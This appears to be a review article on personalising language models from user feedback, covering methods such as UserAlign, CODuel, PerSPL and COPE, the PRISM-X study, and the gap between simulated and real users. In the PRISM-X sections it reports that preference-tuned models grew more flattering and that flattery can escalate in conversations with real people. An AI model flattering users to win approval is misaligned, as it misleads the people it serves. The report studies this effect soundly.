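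A test of the method included 960 online workers. Half role-played a persona, and the others followed their own tastes. At the end, each participant compared the selected answer with the model's default answer. The table shows how often those following their own tastes preferred the selected answer.

| How the system selected the answer | Food, 5 comparisons | Food, 10 comparisons | Images, 10 comparisons | Images, 20 comparisons |
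|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random from the pool | 43.8% | 43.8% | 42.3% | 42.3% |
| From replies to random questions | 73.3% | 76.7% | 78.3% | 79.2% |
| UserAlign | 79.2% | 85.8% | 79.8% | 82.4% |

On food questions, five well-chosen comparisons worked about as well as ten random ones. On images, the difference was within the margin of error (each figure has a standard error of 3 to 4 points). Role-players gained more from UserAlign, with 89.2% against 78.3% after ten food comparisons, perhaps because a written persona is easier to follow consistently than one's own taste. The study didn't include the candidate most people liked as a baseline, so some wins may reflect popular answers rather than personal ones.

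A UserAlign session took 7.5 minutes on average and resolved a single request. UserAlign treats each request separately, so users have to start again with each new one.

### Showing a worse answer in order to learn

A system that shows only the answers it currently rates highest may never get feedback showing that the user would prefer something else. To get that feedback, it sometimes has to show an answer it rates lower.

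*Bridging Exploration and Persona* (Mao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives an explicit rule for this trade-off. Its method, ID-TAP, pairs the option it currently rates highest with a challenger. For each possible challenger, it squares the expected loss in quality, divides by the expected gain in information, and picks the lowest ratio. Suppose one challenger is 0.1 points worse than the top-rated option and offers 0.05 units of information, and another is 0.3 points worse and offers 0.2 units. The ratios are 0.2 and 0.45, so ID-TAP shows the first. If the second offered 0.5 units, its ratio would fall to 0.18 and ID-TAP would show it instead.

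ID-TAP chooses among 400 descriptions of how the assistant should behave, all written from the user's history, and it reuses evidence from similar earlier requests. After ten comparisons per request, its answers beat ordinary ones 83.6% of the time on average, compared with 79.3% for the best alternative. But a simulated user made these comparisons using a reference answer to the same request, so its choices were probably more reliable than a person's.

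*T-POP* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) builds two answers, token by token, for the user to choose between. For the first answer, it picks each token to maximise the language model's own probability plus a learned reward for suiting the user. For the second, it adds a bonus for tokens that lead to text whose reward is still uncertain. It then uses the user's choice to update the reward.

In tests with GPT-4o playing users who wanted a single trait, such as concise answers, scores rose steeply over the first 20 choices and peaked after 40 to 60. Reversing 30% of the choices lowered the score only from 0.656 to 0.649. With half reversed, the choices contain no information about the user, yet the score was still 0.610, compared with 0.451 for an untrained reward model. Unless the run with half reversed was lucky, about three quarters of the improvement in this test had nothing to do with what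 the user chose, so the small drop at 30% is weak evidence that the method is robust to mistakes.

### Learning from earlier users' sessions

T-POP and UserAlign learn each user's preferences from scratch. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, 2026) instead uses what earlier users chose. Its benchmark, TutorDuel, has 350 simulated students who arrive one after another and ask 24 questions each. The system starts with no data about any student. It answers each question in two of six teaching styles: rigorous proofs, worked examples, Socratic questions, analogies, a concise cheat sheet or patient step-by-step coaching. A language model playing the student then chooses between the two answers.

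The benchmark measures regret, which is the value a user loses when the system doesn't show her the best available answer. It counts both answers on display:

regret = 2 × U(best) − U(first shown) − U(second shown)

where U is an answer's value to that student. If the best answer is worth 1.0 and the system shows answers worth 0.9 and 0.6, the regret is 0.5. Some regret is unavoidable, because the system must show two different answers. If the second-best answer is worth 0.9, even a perfect choice of pair costs 0.1, so the excess regret is 0.4. UserAlign's win rate, by contrast, ignores the poor answers a user reads before the final one.

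Puech and colleagues also offer a method, CODuel, which works as follows:

1. Before the system writes any answers, a rater model scores how well each style suits the question. CODuel describes a student by seven weights, one for each style and one for how closely her choices follow the rater's scores.
2. From finished sessions, it learns which combinations of weights are common. This gives a prior for each new student, with some probability reserved for students unlike any so far. Each choice then updates the estimate.
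3. For each possible pair of styles, it adds the expected regret now to the expected regret over the rest of the session, given what the student's choice would reveal. It shows the pair with the lowest total.
4. It uses the prior only while the prior has predicted finished students' choices better than a learner that starts from scratch with everyone.

The third step can favour a worse pair. An extra 0.1 of regret now is worth accepting if it reduces regret by 0.01 on each of 20 remaining questions, but not if only five remain.

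The table shows what share of the excess regret from random pairs each approach removed for three groups of new students. Students in the second group combine traits such as preferred length and tone, and those in the third also have personal quirks, such as disliking numbered lists.

| Approach | New profiles | Combined traits | Traits and quirks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same two styles for everyone | 5% | 17% | 22% |
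| CODuel without earlier students' data | 30% | 27% | 28% |
| Best competing method | 33% | 38% | 38% |
| CODuel | 48% | 44% | 46% |
| Each student's best weights, known in advance | 85% | 81% | 82% |

Earlier students' data made the largest difference, and excess regret was 30% to 35% higher without it. Accepting a worse pair of styles in order to learn about the student hardly mattered. On the students used for development, CODuel did about as well when it minimised only immediate regret, possibly because any choice between two styles already reveals something about the student.

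Using other people's data can also make learning worse. Two competing methods that pull each new student towards the population average removed 23% of excess regret for the new profiles, less than starting from scratch did. With simulated users who had nothing in common, CODuel without its fourth step had 13% more excess regret than a learner that started from scratch, but with that step it did about as well.

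Simulated students with fixed written preferences probably suit this method better than real people would. Two of the researchers judged 204 of the comparisons as they thought the described students would. The language model playing the students agreed with them 74% and 73% of the time, slightly more often than they agreed with each other (70%). This supports using the model to play the described students, but doesn't show that real students differ in these ways. Real students would also have to read two answers to every question, and the style they like may not be the one that teaches them most.

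### Asking in words

An assistant can also ask its questions in words. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (Tsaknakis, Song et al., 2025) tests whether models ask the right questions. A simulated user with up to three hidden preferences makes a request and then answers only what the assistant asks. The assistant has ten questions to find and satisfy every preference. Success rates ranged from 32% to 98%, depending on the task, the topic and the number of preferences. With three hidden preferences, each of the four models succeeded in about 90% of medical cases but in at most about half of shopping cases.

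Broad questions usually worked better at the start. One user wanted restaurant tips for Mumbai and avoided spicy food. GPT-4o-mini asked about cuisine, then the type of restaurant, and learned that the user avoided spicy food when it asked about dietary restrictions in its third question. Qwen2.5-7B asked about Indian regions, dishes from Maharashtra and local festivals, and didn't ask about dietary restrictions until its fifth question.

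Models also lost preferences they had already discovered. The most common errors were to neglect a preference later in the conversation or to apply it only partly in the answer. (The models tested were small and are now dated, so current ones may do better.)

Users can also give feedback without being asked. In a version of the summarising task, the simulated user could comment on a draft instead of answering questions, and GPT-4o-mini's success rate rose to at least 98%, from between 64% and 80%. But the simulated user had a written list of preferences. A person who forms preferences on the spot may find it harder to say what is missing, although a draft gives her something to react to.

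### Turning unlabelled answers into training data

Language models can generate any number of answers that nobody has judged. Xu and colleagues' method, PerSPL, predicts whether each user would like these answers and trains a personalised reward model on the predictions.

Each unlabelled answer comes without an alternative to compare it with, so the system has to predict from the score whether the user would like it. But a Bradley-Terry model only learns score differences between answers to the same prompt. Suppose the chosen and rejected answers score 101 and 100 for one prompt, and 1 and 0 for another. The model ranks both pairs correctly, but the rejected answer to the first prompt scores 99 points higher than the chosen answer to the second. With a threshold of 50, the system would predict that the user likes both answers to the first prompt and neither answer to the second.

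PerSPL deals with this in four steps:

1. **Centring.** While training on real comparisons, it adds a penalty equal to the square of each pair's average score. This pushes the average towards zero. With perfect centring, both pairs in the example become 0.5 and −0.5, and a threshold of zero separates them correctly.
2. **Calibration.** For each user, it takes the scores of the answers she chose and rejected and fits a curve that never falls as the score rises. The curve converts a score into the probability that the answer is one she would choose.
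3. **Pseudo-labels.** It applies the curve to the shared pool of unlabelled answers. With a threshold of 0.8, it labels an answer "liked" if the probability is above 80%, "disliked" if it is below 20%, and skips the rest. The same answer can get different labels for different users.
4. **Retraining.** It trains a fresh reward model on the real comparisons and the pseudo-labels together, then repeats the process.

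### Can a model learn from its own guesses?

One objection is that a model trained on its own predictions will reinforce its mistakes. Suppose it gives a 60% chance that a user prefers longer answers. If it labels the longer answer as preferred in 100 new pairs and retrains on them, its estimate will rise to nearly 100%, although the user hasn't made any new choices. Keeping only labels with at least 80% confidence would exclude this prediction, but not wrong predictions above that threshold.

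Pseudo-labels can still help by extending what the model has learned about a user to answers she has never judged. If the model confidently predicts that she likes plain language, and plain answers in the pool tend to contain everyday examples, retraining can lead it to predict that she will probably like such examples too. That prediction will be wrong if she likes plain language but not everyday examples.

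Xu and colleagues tested pseudo-labels with and without centring, in two settings on each of two datasets. The table gives the range of changes in accuracy.

| Effect of adding pseudo-labels (percentage points) | Seen users | Unseen users |
|---|---|---|
| Without centring | −6.5 to −2.9 | −7.1 to −1.1 |
| With centring | +0.5 to +1.8 | 0 to +0.6 |

The objection is therefore correct for careless pseudo-labelling. Centring made pseudo-labelling useful, but new users, who have the least data, gained the least. The gain also depends on which language models wrote the unlabelled answers. In another test, with 20% of the real labels reversed, pseudo-labels added 3.2 points when the unlabelled answers came from the same models as the labelled ones, and 0.7 points when they all came from other models.

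PerSPL limits the damage by fitting the calibration curves only to real choices. But when a user has made very few choices, one careless click can still distort both the reward model and the curve meant to correct it. Average accuracy doesn't show whether these users get worse answers after each round.

### Predicting the user's score

COPE, which Cao, Yao and colleagues (2026) describe in *COPE*, predicts how a user would have scored the assistant's own answers. Each user has an embedding of ten token positions, about 20,000 numbers in total, which goes before the prompt. After each round of interactions, the system makes three kinds of update:

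- **Learning from comments.** If a user wrote a comment, the system adjusts her embedding so that the model becomes more likely to predict those words.
- **Learning to predict scores.** The model guesses what she would say about the answer and then her score, on a scale from 0 to 3. When she has given a real score, the model earns a reward for a close guess and an extra point for an exact one. This trains both the model and the embedding.
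- **Improving answers.** The model is rewarded for answers that complete the task and please the user. If she gave no score, the predicted score takes its place as a proxy reward.

The experiments used a 1.7-billion-parameter model and 256 simulated users with 51 training interactions each. When users gave feedback in a quarter of interactions, each gave about 13 comments and scores. The test used new tasks that involved preferences the users had already revealed. The overall score, out of 10, equals a personalisation score if the answer completes the task and 0 if it doesn't.

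| Where the system keeps what it knows | Overall score | Personalisation alone |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (original model) | 2.36 | 2.69 |
| History, searched by keyword (BM25) | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Written profile | 3.57 | 3.85 |
| Written profile, with training | 4.45 | 4.59 |
| User embedding, with training (COPE) | 4.58 | 4.62 |
| Written profile and history, with training | 4.76 | not reported |
| User embedding and history, with training | 5.08 | 5.20 |

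Profiles worked better than retrieval here, whereas in the SynthesizeMe experiments past choices helped and personas didn't. A likely reason is that these users explained in words what they liked and disliked, and such explanations are easy to summarise. In addition, a separate, general-purpose model wrote the profiles, while the small assistant had to interpret the retrieved records itself.

Training mattered much more than the choice between a profile and an embedding. Training the model to use profiles added 0.88 points, and replacing the profile with an embedding added another 0.13. On personalisation alone, the two trained versions were practically equal. The embedding had a clearer advantage when combined with retrieval, which added 0.50 points to COPE and 0.31 to the trained profile. Cao and colleagues suggest that a written profile partly repeats what the retrieved records contain.

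A good part of COPE's gain seems to have come from lessons that apply to most users. When users gave feedback half the time, the researchers also tried a version that only improved answers from real scores and left every embedding at its random starting value. This version, the closest the study comes to a pooled model, scored 3.36, compared with 2.36 for the original model and 4.69 for full COPE.

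The predicted scores were useful but far from reliable. When the assistant answered the same request twice, the user and the model preferred the same answer in 73% of cases, excluding those where either had no preference. Even so, raising the share of interactions with feedback from 25% to 75% increased COPE's score only from 4.58 to 4.74. Either the predictions made up for most of the missing feedback, or the small model couldn't make much use of additional feedback.

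COPE also keeps checking its predictions against new feedback. Kongsilp's shopping model, which judged its own outputs without such checks, improved at first and then got worse. But the comments in COPE's experiments listed which of the user's criteria an answer had met or missed, so 13 of them contain far more information than 13 thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. Most real users leave neither comments like these nor ratings.

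### Inventing a longer history

*Reasoning-Based Personalized Generation for Users with Sparse Data* (Ni, Kveton and colleagues, 2026) presents GraSPer, a method that predicts part of a user's history. It is designed for review sites, where more than 95% of users have written at most one review. A network trained on who reviewed what predicts which other products a user would probably review. A language model then writes those reviews, using the user's own texts, texts by the three most similar users and existing reviews of each product. It uses both the real and the generated reviews to write the review the user needs.

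With GPT-4o-mini, a language-model judge scored GraSPer's long Amazon reviews at 0.42, compared with 0.39 for a method that retrieves other people's reviews but invents none, and 0.33 for one that uses only the user's own reviews. GraSPer also adds a reasoning step, so the invented history may not explain the whole difference. Results on other measures were mixed. For long hotel reviews, the method without invented reviews matched the wording of the real reviews slightly better on two of three measures. The reported errors for predicted star ratings are unreliable because several mean absolute errors are larger than the corresponding root-mean-square errors, which is mathematically impossible.

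The invented reviews fill out the user's record with what similar people wrote. They add no new evidence about her, so they help only if she resembles those people. The method also needs products that many people have reviewed, and chatbots have no comparable set of requests shared by many users.

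## Does one person's feedback improve on a good model for everyone?

Part of COPE's and UPSHIFT's gains came from learning what almost any user would prefer. A developer who already has a good pooled model wants to know only how much the answers improve when the system also uses one user's feedback.

That depends on how often people firmly disagree with the majority, and on whether a system can tell when they do. Suppose a user prefers the answer that most people reject, and picks it with probability q. A perfect personal model predicts her choice correctly with probability q, and a pooled model with probability 1 − q. If such cases make up a share m of all comparisons, personal information can raise accuracy by at most

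m × (2q − 1)

Suppose each user tends to disagree with the majority in 10% of comparisons, and chooses against it 80% of the time in those cases. Predicting the user's usual choice instead of the majority's would raise accuracy in those cases from 20% to 80%, so personalisation could add at most 6 percentage points to overall accuracy. A system that recognises a fifth of these cases gains 1.2 points, minus whatever it loses by treating ordinary cases as exceptions.

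### The argument against averaging

In her June 2026 position paper, Gârbacea argues that language models should learn individual preferences instead of aggregated ones. She calls the result of pooling "preference mediocrity", where a model trained for an average user suits nearly everyone imperfectly. Mismatches add up across traits, so if tastes in formality, detail and tone each split 60/40 independently, only 22% of people (0.6³) share the majority taste on all three. Gârbacea calls personalisation a Pareto improvement, because it helps people with minority tastes without making answers worse for anyone else. That is true only if the system identifies those people correctly, since a majority user mistaken for one of them gets a worse answer.

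Gârbacea answers several objections, two of which matter most here. The first is that pooled models already satisfy most users, so the gains from personalisation may not justify its cost and risk. She replies that users have never seen the personalised alternative, and that average satisfaction doesn't show how badly pooled models serve some people. The second is that preferences are too unstable to learn from. She replies that some, such as communication style, are fairly stable, while others should change with the situation, so unstable preferences call for better modelling. But a system needs enough data to tell stable preferences from changing ones, and Chen, Zheng and Zhu found in their analysis of PRISM that six conversations per person were not enough.

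Gârbacea would let style, tone, length and format vary between users, but keep factual accuracy and safety the same for everyone.

Her main evidence of a practical benefit is that personalised models beat non-personalised ones by 15% to 30% on LaMP. However, LaMP's user records closely resemble its test tasks, so this is weak evidence about chatbots. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) ranked language models separately for each of 115 Chatbot Arena users with at least 25 votes. The correlation between these individual rankings and the overall ranking averaged 0.43 with Elo ratings, which change a little after each vote, and 0.04 with Bradley-Terry scores.

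Noise could explain much of this disagreement. Each user had sent 59 different prompts on average, and there were 20 models, so a typical model appeared about six times in one person's votes. By the 2/√n bound, the standard error of its score is at least 0.82, which is the difference between winning half of all comparisons and winning 69%. The gap between the two correlations also suggests noise, because both methods use the same votes. A model that won its only two comparisons can get an extreme Bradley-Terry score, whereas each vote moves an Elo rating by at most 32 points. Simulating users who all share the overall ranking would show how low the correlations fall by chance.

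Some of the differences may also come from what people ask about. The topics and style of users' prompts helped predict their personal rankings, but a pooled model already has the prompt as input.

*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) suggests that there is room to improve on general-purpose models. On its user-specific preferences, the best of them, Gemini 3 Flash, stayed below 76% accuracy in every domain, while the benchmark's oracle was almost always right. This gap shows how much a system could gain by knowing what each user wants, but not how much it can learn from a few ratings.

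### PRISM-X: four models judged by the people they were trained on

*PRISM-X* gave people the comparison that Gârbacea says they lack. Kirk and colleagues invited PRISM's participants back in September 2025, almost two years after they had rated answers for the original dataset. Of the 1,500 people, 530 took part, and each of them talked to four models:

- **Base:** Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters, as Meta released it.
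- **Pooled:** the same model after DPO training on all PRISM participants' preferences.
- **Personal:** the same model trained with P-DPO, using an embedding learned from the participant's own ratings.
- **Profile:** a Llama model with 8 or 70 billion parameters and a description of the participant in its prompt. The description contained either demographic details alone or those details plus GPT-4o's summary of the participant's stated preferences, conversations and ratings.

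Participants didn't know which model was which. They completed four rounds: one on any topic, one on their values, one on a controversial subject and one on their emotional wellbeing, which the original study had not covered. In each round they wrote an opening prompt, saw all four models' answers and picked a favourite. They then talked to all four for at least two minutes, ranked them, rated each conversation from 0 to 100 and stated the most they would pay for a weekly subscription.

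| Model | First choice after one answer | Rating compared with base | Weekly price compared with base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.8% | +5.78 | +$0.43 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.33 | +$0.33 |
| Base | 22.0% | – | – |
| Profile | 17.7% | −3.61 | −$0.22 |

Pooled training alone produced three quarters of the personal model's gain in ratings. Among participants whose first choice was one of the two tuned models, 53% chose the personal one and 47% the pooled one. The evidence that the personal model was better is borderline. After correction for multiple tests, its lead of 1.46 points in ratings over the pooled model is statistically significant, but its leads in first choices and price narrowly miss significance. The final rankings show no clear difference between the two models. This fits the result of Chen, Zheng and Zhu, in which the most useful personal information added 0.13 points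 of accuracy to a pooled model.

Kirk and colleagues had expected that pooling data from users with contradictory preferences might make the model worse for each of them. They found no sign of this, and suggest that most users share enough preferences to benefit from each other's data.

Conversations with the personal model averaged 65 points, which puts the base model at about 59. The profile model averaged 59 when the profile included a preference summary, but 52 when it had only demographic details such as age, gender and job. Demographic details alone therefore did about 7 points worse than no profile. Adding the summary made up that loss but brought no gain over the base model.

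Participants also picked the answer that felt most personalised to them. In 79% of cases, they picked the answer they liked best, so people may think an answer is personalised when it is simply better.

### How much of the result was length

The tuned models' first answers averaged 355 characters, compared with 306 for the base model and 262 for the profile model. Each additional 100 characters multiplied the odds that a participant would choose an answer by 1.57. At that rate, the tuned models' 49 extra characters would multiply the odds by 1.25, which is most of the pooled model's advantage over the base model (1.31). The profile model's answers were 44 characters shorter than the base model's, which would multiply the odds by 0.82, close to its figure of 0.80.

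When Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length, the pooled model's lead over the base model shrank considerably, and the profile model's deficit in choices and rankings was no longer significant. The personal model kept a significant lead on all measures. The researchers take this as a sign that individual embeddings capture more than a preference for longer text. But the personal model also had a different training objective and extra parameters shared by all users, so its lead over the base model may not be due to the participant's own ratings.

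These were all short answers of roughly 50 to 60 words. Someone who prefers 60 words to 50 may still dislike a full page.

Tuning also changed the content of the answers, which GPT-5.4 graded as more specific, more flattering and more like a friend's. Participants gave higher ratings to answers with any of these traits, even after adjustment for length. Specificity had the largest effect. Each extra point for it on the ten-point grading scale added 4.9 points to the participants' rating, compared with 2.3 for flattery.

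### Stable wishes, and a preference for being asked

Between the two studies, the share of participants who used language models daily rose from 5% to 32%. Yet when shown the description of ideal AI behaviour they had written in 2023, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. Just under half made edits, mostly small ones. Among the themes in participants' wishes, only personalised guidance became significantly more common, rising from 42% to 50% of participants.

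This weakens the objection that preferences are too unstable to learn, but by less than one might think from the 92% figure. People tend to agree with a statement they know is their own, and their general wishes can stay the same while their judgements of particular answers change from day to day.

Participants also rated six ways of personalising on usefulness, comfort and how much control they felt each gave them. Methods that ask for judgements or stated preferences averaged 74.2 out of 100, and methods that infer preferences from other data averaged 52.5. People liked inference from physiological responses and psychological characteristics least. Chat history fell in between, because people found it useful but felt it gave them less control. These participants had twice agreed to rate answers for pay, so they may object less than most users to being asked. Still, the methods people find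 most acceptable depend on feedback they rarely give in ordinary use.

### What PRISM-X leaves open

The experiment used small models with simple profile prompts. Kirk and colleagues expect prompting to work better with the strongest models, so the result doesn't establish how well the memory features of ChatGPT or Claude work.

Each participant had rated about 46 answers, but in only about six conversations, which is very little data for learning an embedding. The small personal gain therefore shows how much a short record helps, and a longer one might help more.

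The pooled model also had an unusual advantage because its training data included the participants' own ratings. If people returned to the same subjects in the same style, it may already have fitted them better than a model trained only on other people's ratings would. On the other hand, every participant was a seen user, so the experiment didn't test how well the personal model works for new users.

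### Reward models tested on real choices

Researchers can use reward models to compare many methods on the same human choices. In the *PerSPL* paper, Xu and colleagues did this with two datasets of real people's judgements. For adaptation, 19 unseen users in Chatbot Arena supplied 12 comparisons each, and 20 unseen labellers in Reddit TL;DR supplied 50 each. The table shows accuracy on their other choices.

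| Method | Chatbot Arena, unseen users | Reddit TL;DR, unseen users |
|---|---|---|
| Existing reward model, no further training | 76.9% | 64.6% |
| Pooled model | 78.1% | 64.3% |
| GPO | 77.7% | 64.6% |
| LoRe | 78.4% | 68.4% |
| Meta Reward Modeling (MRM) | 77.2% | 69.8% |
| PerSPL | 81.0% | 70.1% |

The Reddit figures are for training with 100 comparisons per seen user. VPL and PAL scored between 56% and 62%, but here too they ran on GPT-2 and OPT-350M, which are much older and smaller than the models used with the other methods.

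On Chatbot Arena, two of the four personalised methods did worse than the pooled model, and LoRe beat it by 0.3 points. LoRe and PerSPL use the same kind of personal weights, but only PerSPL also learns from unlabelled answers, so most of its 2.9-point lead over the pooled model seems to come from them. A pooled model can learn from unlabelled answers too, but the researchers left existing methods that do this out of the comparison, so the table doesn't show how much of the lead comes from personalisation. The test was also small, with about 285 comparisons from unseen users in each run, so a 2.9-point lead is about eight comparisons.

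The measured gain on Reddit is much larger, at almost six points, but the comparison is with a weak pooled model. That model did slightly worse than the reward model it started from, and its accuracy varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 3.8 points. Cai and colleagues got 67.8% from pooled training on the same dataset with the same number of comparisons per person. PerSPL beats that by 2.3 points, though some of this lead probably comes from its newer reward model.

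Cai and colleagues likewise observe that most personalised methods across the field improve only slightly on pooled training, and that on PRISM the methods that feed user information into a shared model don't beat pooled training. Their own method gained 0.7 points on PRISM with the same underlying reward model. By the formula above, if people with minority tastes follow those tastes 80% of the time, this gain means that the model correctly identified an exception in about 1.2% of comparisons, after subtracting its false alarms.

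### Why the gain depends on the task

Personal data seems to help more on Reddit than on PRISM, even after allowing for the weak baseline. Cai and colleagues attribute this to richer feedback per person. The Reddit labellers also judged summaries every time. If one labeller cares more than the others about covering every detail of a post, that preference affects every summary he judges, and 50 comparisons can reveal it. A chatbot user's 12 comparisons may cover cooking, tax and poetry, and the user may have different preferences for each.

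Pooled models do well on Chatbot Arena, probably because many votes were between a strong model and a weak one. When one answer is clearly better, individual taste seldom changes the choice, so m is small.

When two answers are close, taste matters more, but people are also less consistent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people who had called one answer "much better" picked the same side again 74% of the time, and those who had called it "slightly better" did so 59% of the time. If the two judgements are independent, even a perfect model of each person could predict at most about 85% of choices of the first kind and 71% of the second. Correctly spotting an exception is therefore worth at most about 0.7 of a correct prediction when preferences are strong and 0.4 when they are slight. (The figures come from ten people and 75 comparisons, so they are rough.)

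Personal data should help most when someone often makes similar requests, has stable preferences that differ from the majority's, and has left enough feedback to reveal them. A lawyer who drafts the same kind of letter every day might meet these conditions, but someone who asks a chatbot about something new each time probably won't.

### An experiment that would settle the matter

None of these comparisons isolates the value of a person's own feedback. An experiment could do so by giving each participant answers from the pooled model and from a personalised model run twice, once with the participant's own embedding and once with a stranger's. If both personalised versions beat the pooled model equally, the gain comes from the training method. Only the difference between the two versions measures what the participant's feedback adds. Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues swapped embeddings this way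 when testing UPSHIFT, but their five users were simulated.

The participants would have to be new to the system, with records of different lengths, such as 6, 25 and 100 judgements. They would also have to judge the answers themselves, because the reward models trained for *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) correlated at only about 0.3 with human ratings of personalised answers, and even trained annotators agreed only moderately with each other.

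Such a study would need about 2,200 independent comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting a 53% to 47% preference. *PRISM-X* had 1,984 rounds without technical errors, and one of the two tuned models was the first choice in only about 1,200 of them.

It should also report results for people with unusual tastes separately. An average gain of 1.46 points could mean that everyone benefits a little, or that a tenth of users gain almost 15 points and the rest gain nothing. The second result would support Gârbacea's argument. But if people with unusual tastes still gained only a point or so after giving 100 judgements, developers would do better to work on the pooled model.

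## Do results with simulated users hold for real people?

A study with thousands of human comparisons is too slow and expensive to repeat for every version of a method. Most researchers therefore test on simulated users, and many train on them too. A simulated user can judge any new answer immediately, and the researcher knows its true preferences, unlike a real person's. Zollo and colleagues call human evaluation the gold standard, but argue that it isn't available throughout a method's development.

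### Two ways to build a simulated user

The first way is to mix existing reward models. For the benchmark PersonalLLM, Zollo and colleagues collected answers from eight strong language models to each of 10,402 prompts and scored them with ten reward models. A simulated user is a set of ten weights that add up to one. Suppose a user's weights are 0.7 for a reward model that scores answer A at 2 and answer B at 1, and 0.3 for another that scores A at 0 and B at 3. A's weighted total is 1.4 and B's is 1.6, so the user prefers B.

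The weights come from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to draw random shares. Its parameter α controls how much users differ. When α is very small, almost all of a user's weight falls on one reward model, while a large α gives users similar weights and therefore similar tastes.

The second way is to give a language model a persona, such as a retired nurse who likes gardening, and ask which answer that person would prefer. FSPO and TutorDuel both simulate users this way. Zollo and colleagues argue that personas' tastes are too alike. In a test with 500 personas, a majority chose the same answer on close to 90% of prompts, compared with about half of prompts for their mixtures.

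Varied users aren't necessarily realistic, so Zollo and colleagues also compared the mixtures' answers to opinion-survey questions with those of the US population. The similarity score was 0.839, where 1 means identical distributions. This was higher than any language model scored in the original study of that survey data. But a simulated population can match a real one even if no simulated user resembles a real person. Zollo and colleagues don't claim that their users are realistic. They compare PersonalLLM to ImageNet, an artificial image-recognition test on which progress still carried over to real applications.

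### The same methods on simulated and real users

Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) tested their method, VRF, and its rivals on simulated users from PersonalLLM and on two sets of real people, with the same small language model throughout (*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*). Their results can be used to check whether progress on simulated users carries over to real people. VRF is a factor model that represents each user's tastes as a probability distribution, which is wider when the user has made few or varied choices.

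| Accuracy, average of seen and unseen users | PersonalLLM (α = 0.001) | PRISM | Reddit TL;DR (150 comparisons per seen user) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled model | 90.4% | 60.1% | 60.9% |
| VPL | 86.6% | 59.2% | 57.7% |
| PAL | 89.0% | 60.8% | 61.2% |
| LoRe | 89.0% | 60.0% | 61.7% |
| VRF | 95.3% | 61.8% | 62.9% |

VRF came first in all three columns, which supports the comparison with ImageNet. However, it corrected half of the pooled model's errors on simulated users but only about one in twenty on real people. One likely reason is that a fixed mixture of scores always ranks the same answers in the same order, whereas people often change their minds.

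The size of the simulated gain also depends on a number the researchers choose. With α at 0.001, VRF beat the pooled model by 4.9 points. With α at 0.1, where users are more alike, it won by 1.9. Nor did the order of the other methods carry over. LoRe was 1.4 points worse than the pooled model on simulated users and 0.8 points better on Reddit. (In other papers, LoRe clearly beat pooled models on users built this way, so the training set-up matters as well.)

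### A simulated copy of PRISM-X

Kirk and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-4o playing the participants. It received each person's demographic details, description of ideal AI behaviour and statement of values. In one version, it ranked the models after reading the person's four conversations, and in the other, it ranked them after holding its own conversations with the models. The comparison covers 1,855 rounds from 497 people.

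In both versions, the models' overall popularity correlated strongly with the human results, at 0.99 for the version that read the conversations and 0.98 for the version that held its own conversations. However, a high correlation is easier to reach with only four models, two of which were clearly more popular than the others. On the comparison that matters most for personalisation, the first version ranked the pooled model above the personal one, while the human results narrowly favoured the personal one.

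To compare individual rankings, Kirk and colleagues used Kendall's tau, which counts the pairs that two rankings put in the same order. Suppose a person ranks four models A, B, C, D and the simulated user ranks them A, C, D, B. Four models make six pairs. The rankings agree on A–B, A–C, A–D and C–D, and disagree on B–C and B–D. Tau is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by the number of pairs:

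τ = (4 − 2) / 6 = 0.33

Identical rankings give 1, reversed ones give −1, and random ones average 0.

| Compared with a person's ranking | Mean tau | Pairs in the same order | Same favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated user who read the person's conversations | 0.22 | 61% | 40% |
| Simulated user who held its own conversations | 0.11 | 56% | 32% |
| The person's own ratings in the same round | 0.57 | 79% | 69% |
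| The overall human order, used for everyone | about 0.18 | 59% | 31% |

The last row shows how well one could do by giving everyone the same ranking. It is calculated from the win rates that Kirk and colleagues fitted to the human rankings. The simulated user that held its own conversations did worse than this on tau, and the one that read the person's conversations did only slightly better. Most of the agreement could therefore arise without knowledge of individual taste.

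The tau of 0.57 probably overstates how consistent people are over time, because participants gave the ratings and the ranking one after the other. The 68% agreement after three days in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* corresponds to a tau of 0.36. Using 0.36 instead would leave a smaller gap.

Simulated users can be right on average but wrong about individuals because many of their errors cancel out. For example, the simulated users who held their own conversations ranked the first model listed highest in 45% of rounds and the last model listed highest in 7%, compared with 24% and 29% for people. The order was random, so this position bias helped each model equally and didn't change the overall result, but many individual rankings were wrong. The same bias could make a new method look better than it is if a researcher always listed it first.

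### Different conversations

The simulated users also discussed different topics from real people. They favoured general policy debates, such as universal basic income and remote work. Only the real people's conversations included clusters about abortion, Israel and Palestine, UK immigration, and events after GPT-4o's training data ended. Real people's conversations were also much more varied, especially on emotional wellbeing.

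GPT-5.4 graded the style of messages from real and simulated users on a scale of 1 to 10. Real users averaged 7.3 for naturalness, while simulated users averaged 2.3. Simulated users also flattered the assistant more (3.4 against 1.2) and more often repeated details from their profiles word for word. A method that extracts preferences from conversations will look better than it should if its test users keep restating their preferences.

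These differences changed how the models behaved. In conversations with real people, flattery from either side predicted more flattery from the other in the next message. With simulated users, the model became less flattering when the user became more so. A simulated trial could therefore miss flattery that escalates when the model talks to real people.

The simulated users were realistic in one respect, favouring longer, more specific and more flattering answers about as strongly as people did. Both groups could therefore prefer a method's answers because they are longer, even if the method doesn't adapt to any individual.

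GPT-4o is an old model, and Kirk and colleagues used a simple persona prompt, so these results don't show what the best simulators can do. But other simulators also differ from real people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 31 simulators with 451 people and found the simulators too cooperative and too uniform, which made assistants succeed more often than they did with people. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) also reports a large gap between 24 simulators and real users on coding and writing tasks.

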